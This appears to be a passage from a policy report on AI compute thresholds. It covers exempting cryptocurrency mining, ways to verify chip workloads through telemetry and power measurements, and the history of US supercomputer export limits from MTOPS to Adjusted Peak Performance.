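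### What to attach the exemption to

The table compares the four options:

| Exemption for | What officials must check | How AI could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| A type of chip | Data sheets, purchase records and a sample of machines | Someone builds an ASIC for matrix-multiplication mining that also works for AI |
| A declared use | What the chips do, for as long as the exemption lasts | The owner changes the software, or one calculation does both jobs |
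| A site | What the site contains, again after every refit | The owner replaces the ASICs with AI chips |
| An operator | The company's whole business | A mining company starts selling AI services |

The chip is the best thing to exempt because its abilities don't change after it leaves the factory. The exemption also applies regardless of location or owner, so if a company converts half of a mine to AI, nobody has to decide whether the site still counts as a mine. But this doesn't help people who mine on GPUs. To be exempted, they would have to declare how they use their GPUs, and those declarations are only as reliable as the checks behind them. A drafter can accept weak checks if the exemption only reduces paperwork, but not if it lifts a ban.

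### A sample clause and four cases

Suppose a law requires a report from the operator of any site that can perform more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, counting integer and floating-point operations. For AI chips and GPUs, the operator uses the top speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The following clause would exempt mining:

> (1) When calculating a site's speed, the operator shall leave out any chip that can compute only a proof-of-work function and cannot return the product of matrices that its user supplies.
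>
> (2) The operator shall count every other chip on the site at its top speed, including tenants' chips.
>
> (3) If the counted chips only mine, the operator may file a one-page declaration instead of the full report. The operator shall file the full report before anyone uses those chips for AI.
>
> (4) Training or running an AI model is not mining, even if the same calculation also produces a proof of work.

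| Site | Hardware | Speed counted | What the operator files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC farm | 10,000 bitcoin machines | 0 | Nothing |
| GPU mine | 10,000 RTX 3090 cards | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | Declaration |
| Mixed site | 5,000 bitcoin machines and 1,000 H100s for AI | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | Full report |
| Matrix-multiplication miner, random matrices | 10,000 RTX 3090 cards | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | Declaration |
| Matrix-multiplication miner, matrices from an AI model | 10,000 RTX 3090 cards | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | Full report |

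Without the clause, the ASIC farm would exceed the limit about 9,200 times over. Paragraph 1 exempts the farm completely, and would also exempt BLAKE2b and Kaspa machines. A future ASIC built for Pearl would fail the paragraph's second condition because, even if it had only one function, it could still multiply a model's matrices.

The declaration is hardest to justify for the GPU mine, because its owner has done nothing related to AI and the cards probably have slow connections. The clause still requires it because the owner could start running AI models on the cards within hours. A mine with fewer than about 3,500 of these cards falls below the limit and files nothing. If the law banned large sites instead of requiring reports, paragraph 2 would close a harmless business, and the drafter would have to add a network condition or let the mine continue under inspection.

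At the mixed site, the bitcoin machines don't change the result. The owner can't hide the H100s by calling the site a mine, and an owner who removed the H100s would no longer have to report, without applying for an exemption. Counting tenants' chips matters because converted mines often rent their halls to AI companies.

Paragraph 4 settles how the law classifies the matrix-multiplication miner, but it doesn't help officials tell which kind of matrices the miner uses. The two versions of that site have the same cards and can both send valid proofs to the same pool. Pearl could reject matrices whose numbers don't look like a model's, but Basu found that miners could imitate the simplest statistical signs with almost no extra work. An operator who wanted to avoid the full report could declare that the matrices were random, and officials would need measurements from the machines to disprove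 this.

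## Checking what the machines are used for

A regulator who exempts mining or scientific computing has to find out whether an exempt site does anything else. Proposed international agreements that would ban large training runs but allow other computing need the same information. The available checks range from satellite images to a sensor on every chip's power cable. Closer checks cost more and reveal more about lawful work, so it makes sense to start with the least intrusive check and use closer ones only if the result is inconclusive.

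### Equipment lists, inspections and electricity bills

A regulator can study satellite images and electricity records without entering a site. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. But neither the images nor the records show what the computers are doing. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, as do bitcoin mines, aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts.

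For bitcoin ASICs, an inspection is enough to establish what the machines are used for. The inspector compares the owner's equipment list with purchase records and needs to open only a modest sample of the machines. If 100 of a mine's 10,000 machines contained AI chips, an inspector who opened 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Between visits, the inspector can compare the mine's electricity bill with records from its mining pool, which can estimate the mine's speed from the hashes it submits. An S21 uses 17.5 joules per trillion hashes, so a mine that computes 2 quintillion hashes per second should draw 35 megawatts, plus a little for cooling. If the bill showed 45 megawatts, the owner would have to explain most of the other 10, which could run about 7,800 H100s.

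Inspecting a site full of GPUs shows only that the chips could train a model, so the regulator also needs evidence of what they are doing.

### Declarations and cloud providers' records

The simplest evidence is the user's own statement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power check such statements, much as banks check their customers' transactions. A customer would declare, for example, that it had trained several small models rather than one large one. The provider would compare this with records it already keeps for billing, maintenance and security, and report any mismatch. A technology company that uses its own data centres would have the same duties. Less risky work might need only spot checks, and riskier work continuous monitoring.

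*Governing Through the Cloud* rates record-keeping as "highly feasible" because providers already do it. It also says providers could probably recognise large-scale training and inference from existing data. But they could not verify the details of a customer's code or training data without looking at them.

Often the provider doesn't need to know the purpose, because the number of chips and the hours a customer rented them set an upper limit on the operations performed. A hundred H100s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic for 30 days perform about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A customer would need about 3,900 of them to reach that threshold in a month. The provider can clear everyone well below that level, whether they are designing drugs or rendering a film, and ask only the largest customers what they are doing.

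National laboratories also keep useful records. Researchers usually have to describe their project when they apply for time on a supercomputer, and the scheduling software logs who ran which program on how many chips. These records are good evidence of ordinary scientific work, but a program's name does not prove what the program computed. A laboratory that owns its machine also has no outside provider to confirm what it reports. If the stakes are high enough, a regulator may want measurements from the machines themselves.

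### Recognising a task from a chip's own readings

Workload classification means inferring the type of task from signals such as power draw or memory use. Security researchers developed some of its techniques to catch criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, used counters built into ordinary processors, which record events such as memory reads. They mined 11 cryptocurrencies and ran 11 other tasks, including a molecular simulation, a video game and a small machine-learning program, recording each one 50 times on each of two laptops. Their better classifier distinguished mining from the other tasks with 99.9% to 100% accuracy, and five seconds of data were enough.

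Mining is easy to recognise because the machine keeps repeating the same calculation. The classifier also recognised bitcoin mining programs it had not seen before, since they all compute the same hash. But patterns learned on one type of processor did not work on another. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) extends the idea to graphics cards, using measures that include how much the card's load varies.

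Recognising AI training is a newer problem. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested nine models of Nvidia GPU. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They made 867 runs of AI training, 352 of inference and 185 of other kinds, including 65 of scientific computing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining and 36 of rendering or video processing. Most of the remaining 48 were of idle GPUs.

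The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, including average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not. They kept all the windows from each run together, so they never tested the classifier on part of a run it had learned from.

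The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). These figures cover the whole collection, including training that the researchers had deliberately disguised, which lowers the accuracy of such methods. On ordinary work, a classifier that had learned from eight of the GPU models was at least 99% accurate on the ninth. Accuracy was lower on unfamiliar tasks, averaging 97.6% when Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a kind of ordinary work they had left out of the examples. This matters for laboratories because scientists write new programs all the time.

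### Measuring the electricity from outside

Built-in readings come from software that the machine's owner controls, so a regulator who does not trust the owner may prefer a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million measurements a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of language model training, language model inference and non-AI work, using 17 language models. Their classifier separated the three classes with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Training stood out because the GPU regularly pauses its heavy calculation to update the model's parameters, which draws less power.

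The result is weaker evidence about scientific computing than it seems, because the collection contained no complete scientific program. It also contained no mining. The 25 kinds of non-AI work were an idle GPU and short test routines, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and multiplying matrices. A weather simulation combines many such routines and exchanges data between chips.

A meter on a whole building would be less intrusive than a sensor on every GPU. In a large training run, all the GPUs alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for this rhythm in simulated power data from a data centre. The method detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only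 two readings a second.

But the meter detects a rhythm that programs other than AI training can share. Kimpson and colleagues also tested five simulated loads that did not train a model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle and an AI service whose requests arrived at regular intervals. Their classifiers labelled each of the five as training in at least 97% of recordings. Supercomputer simulations also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so one with steps of about a second would probably be labelled as training too. A bitcoin mine probably would not, because its machines work independently and so have no common rhythm, but the researchers did not test one.

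Two other methods do not try to identify the kind of work being run. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses power measurements to put an upper bound on undeclared computation. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) send a GPU small test problems and time its responses, which are slower when the chip is busy with other work. This can reveal that a supposedly idle GPU is working, but not whether it is running a simulation or training a model.

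### Comparing the work with a declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) combines measurement with declarations. The inspector records the current while the GPU does its declared work, and a monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, so the inspector doesn't need examples of forbidden work. The study used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, with running a small language model and sitting idle as the declared work. The monitor detected all 188 test episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

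An alarm from this system means that the GPU is running undeclared work, which may or may not be training. When the GPU ran non-AI programs that were not on the list, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms were correct, but a scientist who tried a new program without declaring it would get the same result. The system can also flag declared work that is missing from the recordings. When Kimpson omitted the phase in which the model reads a prompt, the system flagged all of that work. The inspector also needs to make the recordings on several days. When this was done, the system wrongly flagged 0.6% of the model's text generation on the test day. In a smaller test that used a few minutes of recordings from a single day, it wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

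The method would therefore suit a GPU mine much better than a laboratory, because a mine repeats one calculation for months. An inspector could record that calculation over several days and then leave the monitor running. A laboratory may run hundreds of programs that researchers constantly rewrite, and the inspector would need separate recordings of each program.

### False alarms when training is rare

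Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if few of the jobs it checks are training. Suppose a computing centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 train AI models, and Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to whole jobs:

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training jobs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other jobs | 303 | 9,597 | 9,900 |
| Total | 402 | 9,598 | 10,000 |

Only about a quarter of the flags are correct. In the experiment, 97.4% were correct, but slightly more than half of the windows came from training, judging by the published rates. At a laboratory that trains no models, 1,000 jobs would produce about 31 flags, all of them false.

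The rates describe 30-second windows, so applying them to whole jobs is a simplification. If errors were independent, flagging a job whenever any one of its windows looked like training would flag about 98% of innocent one-hour jobs, which contain 120 windows each. Requiring most of the windows to look like training would flag almost none. Real errors are probably not independent, since a simulation that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. The 3.06% also combines inference with non-AI work, so the rate for simulations alone could be higher or lower.

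The centre can reduce false alarms by making the classifier more cautious, but the classifier would then miss more training. If recall stayed the same, the false-positive rate in the example would have to fall to 1% for half of the flags to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

Checking the size of each job first works better. Suppose only 200 of the 9,900 other jobs use enough computing power to matter under the rule. If the centre classifies only large jobs, false flags fall from 303 to about six. Staff can resolve those six by asking the researchers for the program and its results.

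How much a false alarm harms a laboratory or a miner depends on what happens after a flag. Under a reporting rule, the owner answers a few questions. If a flag automatically cut the power, it could stop a simulation that had been running for weeks, or deprive a GPU miner of income until the dispute was settled. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate without assuming a violation. The same approach is sensible for computing, since none of these experiments supports treating a flag as proof.

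### What the experiments leave untested

The experiments cover few machines and not much of the work that a rule might catch by mistake:

| What the method uses | Hardware | Mining tested | Scientific computing tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor counters | Two laptops | 11 cryptocurrencies | Molecular simulation and modelling |
| Built-in GPU readings | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight GPUs together | 36 runs | 65 runs |
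| Current to one GPU | One H200 | None | Short test routines |
| Power of a whole data centre | Simulated | None | A simplified non-AI program |
| Comparison with declared work | One H200 | None | Short test routines |

El Capitan has more than 44,000 AMD processors, whereas the largest experiment on real GPUs used eight Nvidia chips. Training on thousands of GPUs may be easier to recognise because the chips have to exchange so much data. But large simulations also exchange a lot of data, so a classifier could confuse the two more often at that scale. A good test would be to run a classifier on a working supercomputer and check its results against the laboratory's own job records.

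Better data would not resolve cases where the categories overlap. A laboratory that trains a model to predict the weather is doing both science and AI, and proof of work based on matrix multiplication can be both mining and AI. A classifier that labels the weather run as AI training is correct, but the label doesn't show whether the model is general-purpose or how much compute its training used in total. Reuel and colleagues list it as an open question whether classification can determine that a training run exceeds a given threshold. They add that any method would have to keep up with changes in chips, software and algorithms.

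### Privacy and cost

Built-in GPU readings show how hard a chip is working, but contain none of the user's code, data or model parameters. More detailed measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research by others that used physical signals from GPUs to work out the structure of neural networks, and even to reconstruct users' text. A laboratory that simulates nuclear weapons is unlikely to let an outside agency measure its chips ten million times a second. One compromise would be to analyse the measurements on site and send the regulator only the classification.

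*Governing Through the Cloud* notes that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals' data but usually place fewer limits on data about companies. A drug company that rents GPUs for simulations would therefore need the monitoring law itself to include confidentiality rules. Secure areas on a chip might one day let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. But Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken such protections, and that today's GPUs have no trustworthy way of recording their own use.

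Collecting the built-in readings takes almost no resources and does not measurably slow the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari describe another monitoring system whose detailed profiling tool adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to a program's running time, which no laboratory could accept for continuous monitoring. Electrical current sensors do not slow the chips, but El Capitan would need more than 44,000 of them if each processor had its own, and the regulator would probably need staff on site to protect them.

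Investigating alarms could cost more than the equipment. If each of the 303 false flags in the example took half a working day to resolve, one inspector would need about 150 working days for all of them. Constantly monitoring individual chips could create far more work. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if that rate held for each GPU in a cluster of 50,000, inspectors would receive about 5,700 false alarms an hour. They would have to combine signals from many chips before deciding whether to visit.

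## Revising the limit as ordinary computers get faster

A fixed limit that exempts ordinary users when a rule takes effect may cover them a few years later as their computers get faster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends pairing every threshold with a way to update it, and Sastry and colleagues include periodic revision among their guardrails. The US government has faced this problem for decades with its export limits on fast computers, which in 1999 covered a desktop machine that any American could buy in a shop.

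### Export limits in MTOPS

In 1991 the Commerce Department began rating computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters calculated the rating from a machine's specifications instead of running a test. The rating included integer and floating-point operations, weighted by the length of the numbers, so a 32-bit operation counted two-thirds as much as a 64-bit one. Each extra processor added slightly less than the first. *Prepared Statement of Dan Hoydysh* (Hoydysh, 1999), testimony to Congress for a coalition of computer companies, lists one 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon at about 1,300 MTOPS and eight together at about 9,000.

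From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The government sorted countries into four tiers, with close allies in tier 1 and states such as Iran and Libya, to which it allowed almost no sales, in tier 4. Most of the argument concerned tier 3, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers there above these levels:

| Revision | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
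|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed these changes in *Export Controls* (2002). It found that the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold in eight years, which means it doubled about every ten months. Chips that doubled in speed every 18 months would have improved only about fortyfold in that time. The limit rose faster because officials based it on the servers they expected companies to sell, which contained four, eight and eventually 32 processors. But officials raised it in jumps, and in 1999 personal computers exceeded the limit for military buyers before the next increase took effect.

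### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

On 31 August 1999, Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, calling it the first personal computer with supercomputer-level performance because it could perform more than a billion floating-point operations per second (Apple, 1999). Export law instead measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), with a limit of 2,000. Hoydysh put the 450-megahertz G4 at 2,775 MTOPS. IBM's Aptiva, a PC with an AMD Athlon chip, was also over the limit, at 2,130.

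The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) sets out the rules that applied. A company needed a licence to sell a G4 to a military user in a tier 3 country. It could sell one to a civilian there if it notified the bureau in advance and no government department objected within ten days, and it had to report on the sale afterwards. Sales to tiers 1 and 2 needed no licence.

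The rules therefore did not ban civilian sales in tier 3, though notices and reports were impractical for a mass-market product. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press article that said Apple had been unable to market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January. That matches the number of countries in tier 3.

Apple used the restriction in an advertisement for the G4. The narrator said the US government had classified a personal computer "as a weapon" and called Pentium PCs "harmless", according to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*. The advertisement didn't mention the Athlon. The claim about the weapon classification was false. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* points out that the law also covered civilian goods that could add to a country's military potential, and the G4 belonged in that category.

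President Clinton announced the higher limit on 1 July 1999, two months before Apple launched the G4. It did not take effect for military buyers until 23 January 2000, because a 1997 law gave Congress 180 days to review such changes. The restriction on the G4 lasted less than five months.

Sony's PlayStation 2 fell under a similar rule in Japan. According to press reports in April 2000, the trade ministry classified the console as a general-purpose product related to conventional weapons, because its graphics processing was fast enough to help guide a missile. Anyone taking more than ¥50,000 worth of such goods abroad needed the ministry's permission. The console cost ¥39,800, so a traveller could carry one without a permit but not two. The rule did not ban exports, and Sony launched the console in the United States that October. Sony's publicity stressed a speed of 6.2 billion FLOP/s, a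 product specification rather than a legal classification.

### From MTOPS to Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2000, government and industry experts had told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the rating depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and did not measure how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or move it between processors. In 1997, a group of experts had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

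Buyers could also link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO reported clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, and said the network added only 10–30% to the cost of the computers. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective. In its 2002 report, GAO was more cautious. It noted that clusters were hard to operate and that a higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build.

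In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS for computers with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), after agreeing the change with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls. APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the peak speed in trillions of FLOP/s by a weight, then adds up the results:

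APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + …

R is a processor's speed and W is its weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls 0.3 a rough approximation based on how the two types performed across a range of programs. The new limit was 0.75, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s and other machines at 2.5 trillion.

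BIS stopped counting operations on shorter numbers because cheap processors had become very good at them, and counting them overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. This change protected consumers for much longer than another increase in the MTOPS limit would have. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, released in 2025, performs about 1.6 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s. Using the weight for non-vector processors, its APP is about 0.5, which is still below the limit set in 2006. The Export Administration Regulations still used APP in August 2026.

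An AI rule can't copy this solution, because AI and modern games both depend on the short-number arithmetic that APP ignores.

### How long a chip limit would last

The total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's flagship gaming cards shows how quickly they approach a fixed limit. The score was about 2,270 for the RTX 3090 in September 2020, 5,280 for the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and 6,700 for the RTX 5090 in January 2025. That is an average increase of 28% a year. The time until a future card reaches a limit is:

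t = ln(L ÷ S) ÷ ln(1 + g)

L is the limit, S is the current card's score and g is the annual growth rate. Growth has been uneven, at about 51% a year between the first two cards and 11% between the last two, so the table includes the slower rate as well as the average:

| Chip limit (TPP) | Year reached at 11% growth | Year reached at 28% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000, about one H100 | 2033 | 2028 |
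| 21,000 | 2036 | 2029 |
| 50,000 | 2044 | 2033 |

These are trend lines, and actual cards may not follow them exactly. Nvidia releases a new flagship only every two years or so, and it could slow a card's AI circuits to stay below a limit, as it has done for China.

The same growth reduces the number of cards needed to reach a cluster limit. The next table uses Executive Order 14110's limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, counted in 8-bit arithmetic, and the much lower limit of 16 H100s from one proposed treaty. The projections assume 28% growth.

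| Flagship card | Cards to reach 10²⁰ operations per second | Cards about equal to 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 352,000 | 112 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 151,000 | 48 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 119,000 | 38 |
| Projected for 2030 | 35,000 | 11 |
| Projected for 2035 | 10,000 | 3 |

At 11% growth, the 2035 figures would be about 42,000 and 13. No household could reach the executive order's limit either way. If the treaty limit included gaming cards, it could eventually apply to one enthusiast with two computers.

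Raising the export limit to protect gamers would also exempt older AI chips. Officials would have to raise the main chip limit from 4,800 to about 7,000 to exempt the RTX 5090, and that would also exempt the A100, which scores 4,992. Ten thousand A100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 93 days. The A100 is as capable as it was when the controls began, even though a gaming card now outscores it.

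### Reviews, delegation, indexing and expiry

A scheduled review makes officials reconsider the limit before it causes problems. The 1997 expert group recommended a review every two years, and the Clinton administration planned one every six months. Doing each review properly takes work. The 1997 law required the President to report on three matters before raising the limit: whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the newly exempted computers would have, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the report for August 2000 covered only 22 of 172 known military uses.

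The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was worse. Industry had predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and the government accepted this without an independent study. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the President's report and found that only Unisys made such a server. Exporters also gained little, since they had applied for only 16 licences in 2001 for computers at or above the old limit, and the government had approved 15. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that the government had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control, rather than on military uses.

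An AI regulator could avoid this mistake by listing the AI chips or models that fall between the old and new limits and assessing what they can do. It should also use actual sales. In the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), GAO's witness complained that officials had relaxed the export limits based on expected sales.

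Legislative review adds delay. Hoydysh told Congress that computer products typically had a three-month cycle, so a 180-day wait could outlast a product. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Fred Thompson asked how short the period could become before Congress lost effective oversight.

An agency can revise a limit faster than a legislature can. BIS can change its export limits without first inviting public comment, because rules involving foreign affairs are exempt from that requirement. But an agency can also leave an outdated number in place. One BIS regulation exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress. From 1998 the controls began at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption covered nothing, yet BIS did not remove it until 2006. International limits are even harder to update, because the member countries must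 agree. In 2002 the American limit was 190,000 MTOPS, while the other Wassenaar members' limit was still 28,000.

Indexing would adjust the limit automatically. Sandia National Laboratories suggested setting it at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced processor, using sales figures to determine which processors counted as mass-produced. Other experts proposed controlling any computer fast enough to enter the TOP500 list. Both methods would keep ordinary computers below the limit, but a TOP500 index would always catch scientific supercomputers and could miss AI clusters with little 64-bit capacity.

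The Defense Department refused automatic indexing in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. A US official told GAO that a sales-based index would not reflect national security interests, which is a good reason to doubt one. An index makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, but not if the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because that danger doesn't fall when faster chips go on sale.

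An expiry date forces legislators to decide whether they still want the limit. If they do nothing, the rule lapses for dangerous AI as well as for gamers, unless the government keeps it in force another way. When the Export Administration Act, the legal basis for the export limits on computers, expired in 1994, Presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force. Expiry works best for a temporary measure such as New York's two-year mining moratorium.

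### Updating clauses in current laws

Several current rules allow for changes, but none of those in the table changes its number automatically as computers improve:

| Rule | Who can change the number | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | New law, after yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
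| US Treasury investment rule | Treasury Department | New regulation |
| US chip export controls | BIS | New regulation |

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can therefore lower the thresholds as well as raise them. California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

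Faster gaming cards are no reason to raise a limit on training compute, since games never count towards it. A chip or cluster limit needs two numbers that officials can change separately. The first would be the speed at which data-centre hardware becomes covered, and an agency would raise it only after assessing the AI systems that would no longer be covered. The second would be the speed up to which consumer products are exempt, and it could follow the fastest gaming cards on sale. BIS now uses a TPP of 4,800 for both. If it raised only the number for gaming cards, it could exempt the RTX 5090 and still control the A100. It would then need to limit how many exempt cards a buyer could install in one data centre.
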